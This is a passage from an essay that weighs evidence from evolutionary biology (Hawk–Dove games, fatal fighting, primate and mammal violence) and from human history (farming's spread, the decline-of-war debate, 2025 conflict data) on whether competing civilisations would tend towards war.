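These transitions are important counterexamples to the argument from nature. Selection has repeatedly turned rivals into partners so closely joined that people now think of them as one organism. But the parts do not necessarily benefit. Huxley wrote of the hive in *Evolution and Ethics* that "each bee has its duty and none has any rights". A civilisation as united as a hive might never have a civil war, but its members might have very little worth living for.

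### Wright's trend towards larger societies

The journalist Robert Wright extended this history to human beings in *Nonzero* (1999). The title refers to non-zero-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. A fisherman with too many fish and a farmer with too much grain can both gain by trading. Wright argues that new technologies, such as writing and money, keep creating opportunities for mutual gain, over longer distances and among more people. Societies that develop the trust and institutions to use these opportunities tend to grow and spread.

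Wright describes the result as a long trend from small bands to villages, chiefdoms, states and a worldwide economy. He accepts that not every society moves steadily in this direction, since empires collapse and wars destroy trade. But he thinks the trend continues because useful inventions usually survive somewhere and spread again. He sees a similar trend in the history of life and expects the human one to lead towards some form of world governance.

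Assadi compares the evolution of organisms with the history of human societies. The most complex organisms were at first single cells, then simple bodies such as sponges, then bodies with specialised parts, and then animals that live in groups. Human societies went from bands held together by kinship to ancient Rome and China, and then to a world economy dominated by one or a few superpowers. He says it may be reasonable to extrapolate to a world government, but then gives reasons for doubt. If the extrapolation is right, selection would eventually produce an institution that could stop competition among its members.

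### Peace inside the group and war outside it

The main reply is that groups often cooperate to compete with other groups. Peace within a hive helps its bees collect nectar before rival insects do. Huxley's *Evolution and Ethics* applies the same reasoning to people. Other things being equal, the tribes that kept the best order and whose members supported each other most loyally would outlast the rest. Huxley thought a society that followed the golden rule towards outsiders would be giving up the struggle for existence, and would have to accept that others would be "masters of the earth".

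Some of Kropotkin's own examples support this reply. He describes ants sharing swallowed food with any hungry member of their nest, but he also mentions the "terrible" wars between species and the atrocities committed in them. If an ant refuses to feed a companion during a battle, its own side may attack it more fiercely than they attack the enemy. In *Justice and Morality*, he lists animal customs that he regards as the beginnings of morality, including pelicans cooperating to drive off another flock that comes too near. Kinna notes that he also recognised that mutual aid in early human societies was limited outside the clan or tribe.

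Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled this connection in "The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War", a 2007 paper in *Science*. They asked how people could have evolved both to make sacrifices for their own group and to be hostile to outsiders, when either trait seems to put an individual at a disadvantage. Altruists make sacrifices that benefit the whole group, while "parochial" people, who are hostile to outsiders, miss the gains from dealing with them peacefully.

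In the model, people live in small groups meant to resemble those of early humans. Each person is either altruistic or selfish, and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists make sacrifices that benefit their whole group, so selfish members do better than they do. When two groups meet, they may trade peacefully or become hostile, and hostility is more likely when they contain many parochial members. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial fight, because tolerant people aren't hostile to outsiders and selfish people won't risk their lives for the group. A group with many more fighters than its rival is likely to win a war, and the winners' descendants replace some or all of the losers.

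Choi and Bowles ran computer simulations of this process over many thousands of generations. Under the conditions they assumed, neither altruism nor parochialism was likely to evolve alone, but the two could evolve together by causing wars. The simulated populations tended to settle into one of two states. In one, most people were selfish and tolerant, and groups traded and seldom fought. In the other, parochial altruists and wars were both common. A population could stay in either state for a long time and then switch quite quickly to the other.

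A simple example shows how a costly trait can spread in this way. Suppose one group of 100 people contains 80 parochial altruists and another group of 100 contains 20, so parochial altruists are half of the total population. The first group wins a war but loses ten fighters, all of them parochial altruists. Parochial altruists are now 70 of its 90 members, or about 78%, down from 80%. But if the winners' children fill both territories in the same proportions, parochial altruists rise from 50% of the total population to about 78%.

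The model shows that war can build cooperation, but not that human cooperation arose this way. Choi and Bowles linked altruism to war by assuming that only parochial altruists fight, but in real groups selfish people may also fight for plunder or because a ruler forces them to. The result also depends on how often early groups fought and how completely the winners replaced the losers. But if Choi and Bowles are right, evidence that a species is generous and cooperative would not show that it is safe to meet, because its members might have become generous within their own groups by fighting other groups.

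In the simulations, the same rules of inheritance and competition can produce either frequent war or mostly peaceful trade. Knowing that selection shaped the species behind an advanced civilisation would therefore not be enough to tell which had happened.

### Why the trend might stop

Wright thinks that war has often pushed people into larger and more cooperative societies. If groups unite because they have rivals, the last step in his trend is unlike all the earlier ones. A tribe that joined another could gain strength against a third, but a world government would have no outside rival unless it met aliens or its own independent colonies. Trade and shared dangers, such as pandemics or climate change, might be enough to unite people without a rival, but earlier unions that formed against an enemy are weak evidence of this.

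Assadi raises the same doubt more simply, by observing that no state has ever ruled the whole world and no organism has ever included all of life, except perhaps the first one before it divided. Every later union has left other living things outside it. Cells that joined to form bodies mostly stopped competing with each other, but the bodies went on competing with other bodies. The same is true of insect colonies.

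The trend may also be weaker evidence of what selection favours than it seems. Wright and Assadi describe the *largest* or most complex unit at each time, while most organisms are still single cells. Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life began near the lowest possible level of complexity, so even changes with no preferred direction would eventually produce some organisms that were more complex. Huxley had already warned that evolution can go down as well as up, comparing life on a cooling Earth to a ball fired from a mortar, whose fall is as much a part of its flight as its rise. A trend towards larger societies could likewise end if the conditions that produced it changed, for instance if people settled planets too far apart to trade.

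Human societies also differ from bodies in ways that might keep them from uniting so fully. Tomasik points out on Reducing Suffering that conflicts inside a state determine its policies, whereas the cells of a body carry out instructions in their shared DNA. A politician may start a foreign war to defeat a rival at home, even if the country loses by it, but a liver cell has no comparable way to gain power by making the body fight. A world government might therefore stop wars between states and still contain factions that want to break it up or take it over.

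Tomasik would be more optimistic about a future without Darwinian competition, but he doesn't expect it to be free of suffering. A unified civilisation might simulate the evolution of life, with all the pain it involved on Earth, or create minds that learn through something like pain. Even if Wright's trend reached completion and ended war, the outcome could still be harmful.

Nature therefore contains precedents for both peace and war, and anyone who predicts the future from one of them has to explain why that precedent applies. Two civilisations could resemble two cells of one body, or two ants' nests in the same meadow. Cells cooperate because they have nearly identical genes and can rarely leave descendants except through the body. Colonies founded by one civilisation might have nearly identical values, but they could reproduce separately, and civilisations from different planets would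 lack both reasons to cooperate. Such civilisations seem more like the two nests, but even that comparison doesn't settle whether they would fight, since Kropotkin reports that two ants from hostile nests avoid each other when they happen to meet.

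## How violent nature is

Animals can compete without violence. Two ants that avoid each other, for example, may still be competing for the same seeds. A list of animals that kill their own kind, such as Freitas's, shows that competition can turn violent, but not how often or under what conditions. The third step of the argument from nature depends on both.

### What living things do to one another

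A lion kills zebras but does not compete with them, since it eats better where zebras are plentiful. Predation accounts for much of the violence in the popular picture of nature, but it is a poor guide to how civilisations would treat each other. Predators have to eat other living things, whereas a civilisation could take energy and matter from uninhabited stars, where nobody would resist. It would not resemble a predator unless it needed something that only other civilisations could supply, or consumed whatever lay in its path, like Carlsmith's locusts.

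A tapeworm feeds in its host's gut and usually dies if the host does. A civilisation that lived on tribute from a richer neighbour would be a kind of parasite, with a similar reason to keep the neighbour alive.

Living things can die of starvation or cold without any opponent, as in Kropotkin's Siberia or Huxley's Atlantis. They can also kill a rival by taking what it needs, as the stronger plants did on Darwin's plot of turf. Ecologists call this exploitation competition, and Hanson's colonists compete this way when they race to reach a star first.

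Fights within a species are the closest parallel to war between civilisations. Two stags want the same hinds, each can hurt the other, and either can walk away. They are rivals because they need the same thing, so the comparison can hold even for civilisations with no common ancestry, if both want the same stars. Raids between chimpanzee bands or ant colonies are a closer match than stag fights, because civilisations would also fight as groups.

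Observers can't always tell whether an animal is killing prey or a competitor. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) reports two attacks in Gabon in which chimpanzees greatly outnumbered a group of gorillas and killed infants. The chimpanzees may have been hunting, removing competitors for food, or both.

### The Hawk–Dove game

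Maynard Smith and Price (1973) observed in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* that animals of the same species usually fight a "limited war" rather than fighting to the death with the best available weapons. This may seem surprising, because when two males fight, the winner usually gains mates, territory or rank, and so leaves more offspring. In many species of snake, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. The long horns of the Arabian oryx point backwards, so two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

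Biologists at the time usually explained this restraint by its benefit to the species, which would suffer if its members kept injuring each other. Maynard Smith and Price thought this explanation could hold only in special circumstances, because a snake that bit its rivals would leave more offspring than snakes that only wrestled. So they looked for how restraint might benefit the individual animal that shows it.

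The reason is easiest to see in the Hawk–Dove game, which Maynard Smith, in an interview for Web of Stories, recalled inventing in Chicago during the Vietnam War. Two animals of the same species meet over a prize worth *V*, measured in offspring. A "hawk" fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs *C*. A "dove" only threatens, and retreats if the other attacks. Two doves each get the prize half the time. Two hawks fight, and each has an even chance of gaining *V* or losing *C*. The average payoffs are:

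| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gains | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| A dove gains | 0 | *V*/2 |

Suppose that a share *p* of the population plays hawk. A hawk then gains *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V* on average, and a dove gains (1 − *p*)*V*/2. While hawks are rare, they do better, because they mostly meet doves and take the whole prize. As they spread, they meet each other more often and suffer more injuries. The mix stops changing when the two averages are equal, so that

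*p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*/2 = 0, which simplifies to *p* = *V*/*C*.

If *V* is less than *C*, this mix is an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Some animals may always fight while others never do, or each animal may fight a fraction *V*/*C* of the time.

If the prize is worth 20 points and an injury takes away 100, hawks make up 20% of the population. Two hawks meet in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of encounters, and only those encounters escalate. Animals gain an average of 8 points per encounter, compared with 10 if none fought, so these rare fights reduce the average gain by a fifth. An animal that plays hawk a fifth of the time has a 2% risk of injury in each encounter. Over fifty encounters, its chance of being injured at least once is about 64%.

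Worse injuries make fights rarer. If *C* doubles to 200, the share of hawks halves to 10%, and only 1% of encounters escalate.

The outcome changes when *V* exceeds *C*. If the prize is worth 120 and an injury still subtracts 100, then against a hawk, another hawk gains 10 on average and a dove gains nothing. Against a dove, a hawk gains 120 and another dove gains 60. Fighting is the better choice whatever the opponent does, so doves die out and every encounter ends in a fight. The animals average 10 each, when they could have averaged 60 by sharing. Selection can therefore produce a population that fights in 4% of encounters or in all of them, depending on *V* and *C*.

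In their own paper, Maynard Smith and Price used a computer to compare five more elaborate strategies. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 if seriously injured, and each dangerous move had a one-in-ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent. The most stable strategy was "Retaliator", which fights harmlessly unless its opponent makes a dangerous move, and then attacks back. Against Retaliators, a Retaliator gained 29 points on average, while an all-out Hawk lost 18.

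Maynard Smith and Price add that Hawks would win if a single dangerous move caused injury nine times in ten, because whoever struck first would usually disable the other before it could retaliate. Hawks would also win if retreating were as harmful as injury, since an animal would then gain nothing by backing down. They expected such deadly weapons to be rare in nature, because kin selection would act against them. But a civilisation can invent such weapons even if natural selection would not favour them, and Torres's and Liu's arguments both depend on weapons that leave the victim no chance to retaliate.

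Animals can limit their fighting without feeling goodwill towards each other. Maynard Smith and Price point out that symbolic fighting with no real aggression behind it would not last, because selection would favour animals that ignored the symbols. Retaliators may go for long periods without injuring each other, but they would still be at war by Hobbes's definition.

### Assessment and ownership

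The animals in the Hawk–Dove game are equally strong and know nothing about each other. Real animals differ in strength and can often find out who is stronger before they fight. Funnel-web spiders disputing a web first vibrate it, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a loser into a winner. By retreating, the weaker animal avoids injury in a fight it would have lost, and the stronger one gets the prize without fighting. If both sides judge correctly, only close matches should lead to fights (*Sequential assessment*, University of Maryland lecture notes), and the closest should last longest.

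Bluffing doesn't necessarily ruin this arrangement. *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* models males that display before deciding whether to make contact and then whether to fight. When the prize was small compared with the harm from losing, most contests ended at the display stage, and it made little difference whether the displays were honest. Civilisations light-years apart might find it much harder to assess each other, and Liu's hunters make it harder still by hiding.

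Ownership can settle a dispute even between equals. Suppose every animal fights if it was there first and retreats if it arrived second, a strategy biologists call "bourgeois". In the example where *V* is 20 and *C* is 100, each animal is the owner half the time, so it averages 10 and no fights occur. A hawk that ignores the rule gains 20 from intruders, who retreat, but averages −40 against owners, who fight, for an overall average of −10. A dove averages 5. The rule is therefore stable, and it avoids all the losses from fighting. Hanson assumes something similar when he lets the first seed to land at a star keep it.

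The biologist Alan Grafen identified a weakness in rules of respecting ownership. When others follow such a rule, the winner of a territory can expect to hold it for a long time, which makes territory more valuable and leaves animals without any worse off. If only owners can breed and vacancies are rare, an animal that respects the rule may never breed, so it has little to lose by fighting. Grafen called this the "desperado effect". If the first settlers of a galaxy had claimed every star, the galaxy might stay peaceful only if latecomers could live well enough without one.

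### When animals fight to the death

Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar developed the general theory in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990). They modelled a contest that ends when one animal gives up or dies, and found that the outcome depends partly on how the value of the prize compares with the value of an animal's future, meaning the offspring it could expect to have apart from this contest.

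*Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* gives the condition as a formula. If *V* is the value of the present contest, *V*ₒ the value of the future and *r* the relatedness of the two animals, fatal fighting can arise when

*V*ₒ/*V* < 1 − *r*.

Strangers, for whom *r* is zero, may fight to the death when the prize is worth more than everything they could expect afterwards. Suppose the prize is worth ten offspring and the future six, so the ratio of future to prize is 0.6. Strangers may then fight fatally, but full sisters should not, because for them 1 − *r* is ½, which is less than 0.6. If the future is worth four offspring, the ratio falls to 0.4, and even sisters may kill each other.

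*Game theory in biology*, a review of the field, explains that at most one newly emerged honeybee queen can inherit the colony, and that the queens fight to the death even though they are likely to be relatives. The review also describes male fig wasps, which fight over the females that emerge in the same fig. Injuries are worse in fig wasp species where fewer females emerge. According to *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, the losers in some of these species rarely get to reproduce, and males do not give up even against stronger opponents. By contrast, male damselflies that lose a mating site can find alternatives.

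Fatal fighting is rare in the animal kingdom, according to *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway*, which describes tiny worms whose males coil round and kill each other inside a dead insect. Such fighting tends to evolve where the prize is a single small, valuable mass and the rivals cannot leave. Dunn (2015) explains that it is rare because the gains from winning a fight rarely outweigh the harm from losing it. Long-lived animals can also wait for another opportunity, as The Conversation's *Every time a fig is born there is a wasp massacre* points out.

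By this reasoning, a civilisation that could expect to live for billions of years should be very reluctant to risk its existence for one more star. But this holds only if it would still have that future after backing down. If it expects a neighbour to destroy it, it has little to lose by fighting, like a honeybee queen, however long it might otherwise have lived.

### How often mammals kill their own kind

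Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected information on more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share of each species' deaths caused by its own members. The average was 0.30%, after adjusting for the fact that related species are not independent evidence. This average is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. Almost 40% of the species had some reported killing of this kind, which is probably an underestimate because information on many species is lacking.

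Related species tend to have similar rates of lethal violence, so Gómez and colleagues could estimate a rate for humans from the rates of other mammals, giving the closest relatives on the family tree the most weight. Without using human data, they predicted that lethal violence would cause 2.0% of human deaths, nearly seven times the mammalian average. Their estimates for the ancestors of all primates and of all apes were similar, at 2.3% and 1.8%.

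They then compared the prediction with skeletons, ethnographic records and official statistics from about 600 human populations. In prehistoric bands and tribes, the share of deaths caused by human violence did not differ significantly from the predicted 2%, but it later rose and fell a lot as societies changed. Some killings may be missing from the skeletal evidence, because many fatal injuries don't damage bone.

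These figures are evidence against competition among mammals usually ending in killing, but they don't show how often animals use lesser force, such as the threats and shoving with which a stag can win a contest. Killing was more common in species that live in groups and in species that defend territories. Humans do both, and a civilisation that held star systems presumably would too.

Critics mainly object that the study combines unlike cases. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner called the human data "a real soup of figures" because they mix individual quarrels with organised aggression and ritualised cannibalism (NPR, 2016). The animal data are just as mixed, because they include accidental injuries and infants whose mothers abandoned them, neither of which involves force against a rival.

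Most of the deliberate killing in other mammals is infanticide, according to Live Science's *Do Animals Murder Each Other?* About 20% of meerkats are killed by other meerkats, and dominant females routinely kill the pups of subordinate ones. Wolves, lions, spotted hyenas and humans are among the few species that regularly kill adults of their own species. In Pacific Standard's *The Nature of Human Violence*, Gómez says he was struck to find high levels of killing outside the carnivores, in rhinos, ground squirrels, marmots and horses.

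Infanticide is weak evidence about civilisations. The lion in the Smithsonian Magazine article gains by killing cubs because he can then mate with their mother sooner, and relations between civilisations have no equivalent. A civilisation might destroy young colonies before they grew into rivals, but it would do so out of fear. When mammals kill adults, the reasons often concern reproduction too. Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías (2021), in *Killing conspecific adults in mammals*, found reports of such killing in over 350 species. They concluded that males kill adults in competition for mates, while females do so mainly to defend their young from infanticide.

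Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, compared types of aggression in 100 species and subspecies of wild, group-living primates. Infanticide occurred in 65% of them, but adults killed adults from other groups in only 22%, and adults from their own group in 19%. Species with one type of killing were moderately more likely to have the others. But species whose members often threatened, chased or bit each other were not clearly more likely to kill. Majolo and colleagues recorded only whether researchers had ever seen each type of killing in a species, so a species with one known case counted the same as a species with a hundred. If civilisations followed the same pattern, frequent disputes between them would be weak evidence that a war was coming.

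### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees provide the best-known cases of one group of animals attacking another. In the 1970s, at Gombe in Tanzania, the primatologist Jane Goodall saw several chimpanzees split off into a new group, and their former companions later killed many of them. Some primatologists doubted that the split was natural, because people had often fed the chimpanzees bananas, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*.

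*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a better-documented case, based on thirty years of observations of the largest known group of wild chimpanzees, at Ngogo in Uganda. The group began to polarise in 2015 and had split in two by 2018. Over the next seven years, members of one group attacked the other 24 times and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Some of the killers had been on friendly terms with their victims for decades. This gives some reason to doubt that a shared past would keep the peace between colonies founded by one civilisation.

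In *Ugandan chimps split into two factions, then killed rivals*, Sandel cautions against calling the conflict a civil war. Genetic evidence suggests that a permanent split of this kind occurs in chimpanzees only about once in 500 years, according to the University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence*. But chimpanzees also kill members of communities that did not recently split from their own. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* (Drummond-Clarke, Fryns and colleagues, 2023) documents one such attack in open, dry country in western Tanzania.

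The Hawk–Dove game helps to explain these raids if we drop its assumption that both fighters run the same risk of injury. Chimpanzees, like other primates, are more likely to kill an adult when the attackers greatly outnumber the victim, and ten chimpanzees that catch one alone run very little risk. For them *C* is close to zero, so even a small prize exceeds it. If this explanation is right, the raids give us reason to worry about any civilisation that could attack without danger to itself, but less reason to worry about rivals that could hurt each other badly.

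Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, but they behave quite differently from chimpanzees. James Brooks, who wrote a commentary on the Ngogo study, says in Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* that bonobos also form stable, distinct groups and can be aggressive. Yet their groups form tolerant, cooperative associations and don't engage in such lethal conflicts. Researchers have studied fewer bonobo groups, so they may have missed rare killings. Gómez and colleagues take the contrast between the two apes as a sign that lethal violence can differ considerably between close relatives. If biologists couldn't predict bonobo behaviour from chimpanzee behaviour, they have much less chance of predicting the behaviour of an alien species from either.

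### Hunger, disease and early death

If animals of the same species cause about 0.3% of mammal deaths, the rest have other causes, such as predators, hunger, disease, cold, accidents, shooting and road traffic. Many of these deaths come early. In a population that stays the same size, each pair leaves on average two offspring that live to breed. If a pair of frogs in such a population produces 10,000 eggs in a lifetime, about 9,998 of them die before breeding, even when frogs never attack each other.

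The number of deaths overstates the suffering, because an egg presumably feels nothing. But early death is also common among animals that have few young and care for them. *A demographic history of a population of howler monkeys* records 18 deaths in a fragmented landscape in Mexico, and 13 of the dead were infants. Attacks by other howlers apparently killed two adults, one of them a mother whose infant died soon afterwards. The researchers saw only one of the deaths, so attacks may also have caused some of the others.

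Starvation, parasites and disease may cause far more misery in nature than fighting does. They can take weeks to kill, although Darwin reassured his readers that death in nature "is generally prompt". Nature can therefore be a precedent for widespread misery even if it isn't one for war. A civilisation that had abolished war would still reproduce one of the worst features of nature if it let its population grow until most of its members were starving.

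Peaceful contests can also waste more than violent ones. Maynard Smith and Price considered rivals that can't injure each other, so the prize goes to whichever persists longer. Both lose time and energy until one gives up. In the stable population, the loss an animal will accept before giving up varies at random around an average of *V*, the value of the prize. Since a contest ends as soon as the less patient animal leaves, each animal loses *V*/2 on average. It also wins *V* half the time, so its average net gain is zero. By comparison, animals in the Hawk–Dove game averaged 8 with a prize of 20, even though they sometimes injured each other.

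## What human history adds

Fig wasps have no courts, treaties or advanced technology, so a defender of the argument from nature may prefer to argue from people. Humans evolved as other animals did, they have technology, and they still fight. Human history also includes meetings between societies with very different levels of technology, which animal contests don't. This history is fairly good evidence that competition can change how nearly everyone lives without anyone deciding that it should, but much weaker evidence about how often advanced societies will fight.

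### How farmers replaced foragers

Twelve thousand years ago almost everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, but very few people still do. According to Assadi, this is mainly because farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and so usually won when the two groups fought over land.

Numbers could have done much of this without the fighting. The archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza modelled the arrival of farming in Europe as a "wave of advance", in which farmers' children settle a short way from their parents and raise large families of their own. If *d* is the typical distance of such a move, *T* the length of a generation and *r* the yearly growth rate of the population at the frontier, the wave travels at roughly

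*v* = *d*√(*r*/*T*).

With moves of 35 kilometres, generations of 25 years and population growth of 2% a year, farming would spread at about one kilometre a year. Archaeologists' dates for the first farms suggest a similar average speed, with farming taking roughly 3,000 years to cross Europe.

Ancient DNA has largely settled the long-standing question of whether farmers moved into Europe or only their methods did. The first farmers of central Europe descended mainly from people in Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and had little ancestry from local foragers. The same Anatolian ancestry appears in Britain along with farming about 6,000 years ago. In the Near East, by contrast, foragers took up farming themselves. The early farmers of Anatolia, the Levant and western Iran were genetically distinct from one another, and each group descended largely from earlier foragers of its own region.

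DNA can't show how much of the European replacement was conquest, because farmers' larger families, new diseases and massacres would all leave foragers with a smaller share of the descendants. Archaeologists have found the remains of 34 people massacred at Talheim in Germany about 7,000 years ago, many of them killed with the stone adzes that farmers used, but the victims were farmers too. Farmers and foragers surely fought in some places, as Assadi supposes, but nobody knows how much land changed hands that way.

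Most of the evidence that early farmers were less healthy than foragers comes from skeletons. Jared Diamond's essay "The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race" (1987) describes burials at Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around 1150. Compared with the foragers before them, the farmers had nearly 50% more tooth enamel defects, a sign of childhood malnutrition, and four times as much anaemia. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of diet and disease from those of ancestry by comparing the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Early farmers were almost four centimetres shorter than expected, relative to earlier foragers.

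Skeletal evidence can be misleading, however. A bone shows damage from a disease only if the person survived long enough for the damage to form, so a cemetery with more damaged bones may hold people who were better at surviving. A growing population also buries more young people because it has more of them. The height results are harder to explain away, but they are weak evidence of whether farmers enjoyed their lives.

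Assadi objects to the word "mistake" in Diamond's title, arguing that a mistake requires someone to have made the decision. Individual families did make decisions, and a forager family with farms on three sides and little game left might sensibly have started planting. But its neighbours had already removed the option it would have preferred, and foragers had no way to decide together whether to keep their way of life.

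In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi admits that there are no memoirs from the period and that farming may have been better. The move to farming would still count as unchosen, because his definition concerns whether people could choose. He judges a change from the standpoint of people who lived before it, since those who grow up with its results will probably find them reasonable. To keep the definition from covering every large social change, he excludes compromises that the main parties could have agreed to in advance, and competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as elections.

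The case therefore supports Bostrom's worry that competition can displace a way of life its members value. It gives less support to a prediction of war, because farmers could have spread across Europe in much the same way whether they killed the foragers, married them or merely had more children.

### Islands out of reach

Some foragers kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. Assadi's example is the Andamanese of the Indian Ocean. Before ships could cross the water reliably, distance in effect gave the most isolated islanders a strong defensive advantage, so they could keep foraging however productive farming was elsewhere.

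The protection ended when ships improved. Britain established a permanent penal colony in the Andamans in 1858, and over the next seventy years the Great Andamanese fell from several thousand people to about a hundred, largely because of disease. The people of nearby North Sentinel Island still live by foraging. They drive off visitors with arrows, but they now owe much of their isolation to the Indian government, which is far stronger and could end their independence, but chooses instead to forbid anyone to approach.

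The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, were descended from Polynesian farmers but became foragers because their crops would not grow there. According to tradition, their leaders had banned killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived on a European ship. The Moriori met, decided to keep their law and offered to share the islands. The newcomers killed around 300 of them and enslaved the rest. Moriori society had lasted for centuries, which shows that a peaceful society can be stable when it has no neighbours, but not that it can survive once other groups arrive.

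A civilisation around a distant star might likewise be isolated only until somebody builds a faster ship. Assadi mentions, however, that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will have permanently isolated groups of galaxies from one another.

### Whether war has declined

If people have become much less violent as their technology improved, more advanced civilisations might be less violent still. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, makes the best-known case for such a decline. In his data from archaeological sites of societies without states, violence caused about 15% of deaths on average. He estimated about 3% for the whole twentieth century, including deaths from genocides and from famines caused by war. European homicide rates fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. The great powers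 have not fought each other directly since the Korean War, a period historians call the Long Peace.

Pinker attributes these changes to governments, trade, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy and better reasoning, not to a change in human biology. He doesn't promise that the changes will last. His prehistoric figure is the least secure. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued that Pinker's sites overrepresent unusually violent places, and Gómez and colleagues estimated a far lower figure for early humans, about 2%.

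The statistical dispute is about war, especially the Long Peace. Among the larger wars between states, a war ten times as deadly as another is only about three or four times as rare, so a single war can kill more people than all the others in its century. A few decades without a large war are therefore weak evidence that the danger has fallen.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) examined more than 500 conflicts over two thousand years, adjusting death tolls for world population. They varied the figures to allow for errors in old reports, and used methods designed for rare extreme events. They found no trend in the time between the largest wars. They also calculated that the average toll of past wars understates the expected future toll, since the worst possible war has probably not happened yet. These results can be a reason to avoid complacency, but with so few enormous wars, the method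 could easily miss a real change that began in 1945.

Aaron Clauset (2018) used better records over a shorter period, covering 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that a process that never changed would fairly often produce a peace like the one since 1945, and would equally often produce violence like that of 1914 to 1945. He calculated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

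A simple example shows why such tests need so many years of data. If wars on the scale of a world war break out at random, once a century on average, the chance of eighty years without one is e^(−0.8), or 45%. If something halved the danger in 1945, the chance is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Eighty years without such a war are therefore only 1.5 times as likely if the danger has halved as if it hasn't changed. At the old rate, the peace would have to last 300 years before its probability fell to 5%. Clauset's result is consistent with war having become much less likely, as he acknowledges. But the length of the peace since 1945 isn't enough to show that it has, so evidence about the causes of peace is needed too.

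Bear Braumoeller avoided part of this problem in *Only the Dead* (2019) by counting all uses of force between states, which are far more common than wars. He calculated their rate relative to the number of pairs of states in a position to fight. Apart from a drop after the Cold War, the rate had mostly risen since the early nineteenth century. He also found no sign that wars, once begun, had become less deadly for the populations fighting them. His counts can show a change in how readily states use force, but many incidents are small, and a world with more border skirmishes could still have fewer catastrophic wars.

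Others have found a decline in the same kind of records. HumanProgress' *battle death rate is declining* mentions a 2018 analysis that treats the Vietnam War as the turning point. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård (2020), who modelled wars of every size, thought 1950 was the most likely date. Competent statisticians have found a turn in 1950, a turn in the 1960s or no turn at all, which suggests that a hundred wars are too few to settle whether or when a decline began.

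### The figures for 2025

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the newest release from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, counts 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts qualified as wars by killing at least 1,000 people each in battle, the most since 1992. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025.

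Annual deaths from organized violence have varied widely in recent years. *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) counts almost 75,600 in 2019, the fewest since the Syrian civil war began. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues) reports 310,000 in 2022 and half as many in 2023. The Peace Research Institute Oslo reports that deaths rose again to 188,000 in 2024. The institute's research director, Rustad (2026), calculates in *Conflict Trends* that conflicts involving states killed more people in battle in the past five years than in the previous twenty. The rise may be continuing. According to the news site Lebanon24, Uppsala's provisional count for the first four months of 2026 was nearly double the count for the same months of 2025.

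A few conflicts account for most of the killing. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 62% of battle deaths in 2025. Deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians rose more than fivefold to 76,500, mostly because of massacres in Sudan after a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher.

Conflicts involving states killed about 153,000 people in battle in 2025, or 1.9 in every 100,000 of the world's population. HumanProgress, a website that collects evidence of progress, gives a peak of 23 in 1953 and a fall of about 95% by 2016, to roughly 1.2. The 2025 rate is well above that low but about a twelfth of the peak. The comparison is rough, because researchers in Oslo compiled the older figures and researchers in Uppsala the newer ones, and Our World in Data's *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region* (2026) notes that the two groups may have classified deaths somewhat differently.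 The record number of conflicts is also less striking than it sounds, since the world has far more states than in 1946 and a conflict needs only 25 deaths in a year to count.

Neither five violent years nor eighty peaceful ones are enough to settle whether violence has declined over centuries. But the five violent years do count against the idea that war between technologically advanced states is dying out by itself.

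### Turchin on meeting an advanced society

Peter Turchin, who uses mathematics to study the rise and fall of societies, thinks that even if Pinker is right, the decline wouldn't show that advanced aliens would treat humanity kindly. In *Aliens*, an essay on his website, he recalls the science fiction he read as a boy in the Soviet Union. Its writers assumed that any civilisation able to travel between the stars would also have achieved communism, and so would be benign. He is almost as doubtful about the rival assumption that every advanced society will be a peaceful democracy with free markets.

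He accepts that a person's chance of dying at human hands has fallen at least tenfold over several thousand years. He attributes this to the growth of societies, an idea he credits to the anthropologist Lawrence Keeley. People learned to cooperate in larger groups, which suppressed violence among their own members. Wars between groups grew larger but killed a smaller share of the people involved. A state of ten million that loses 100,000 soldiers loses 1% of its people, whereas a band of 100 that loses five members in a raid loses 5%.

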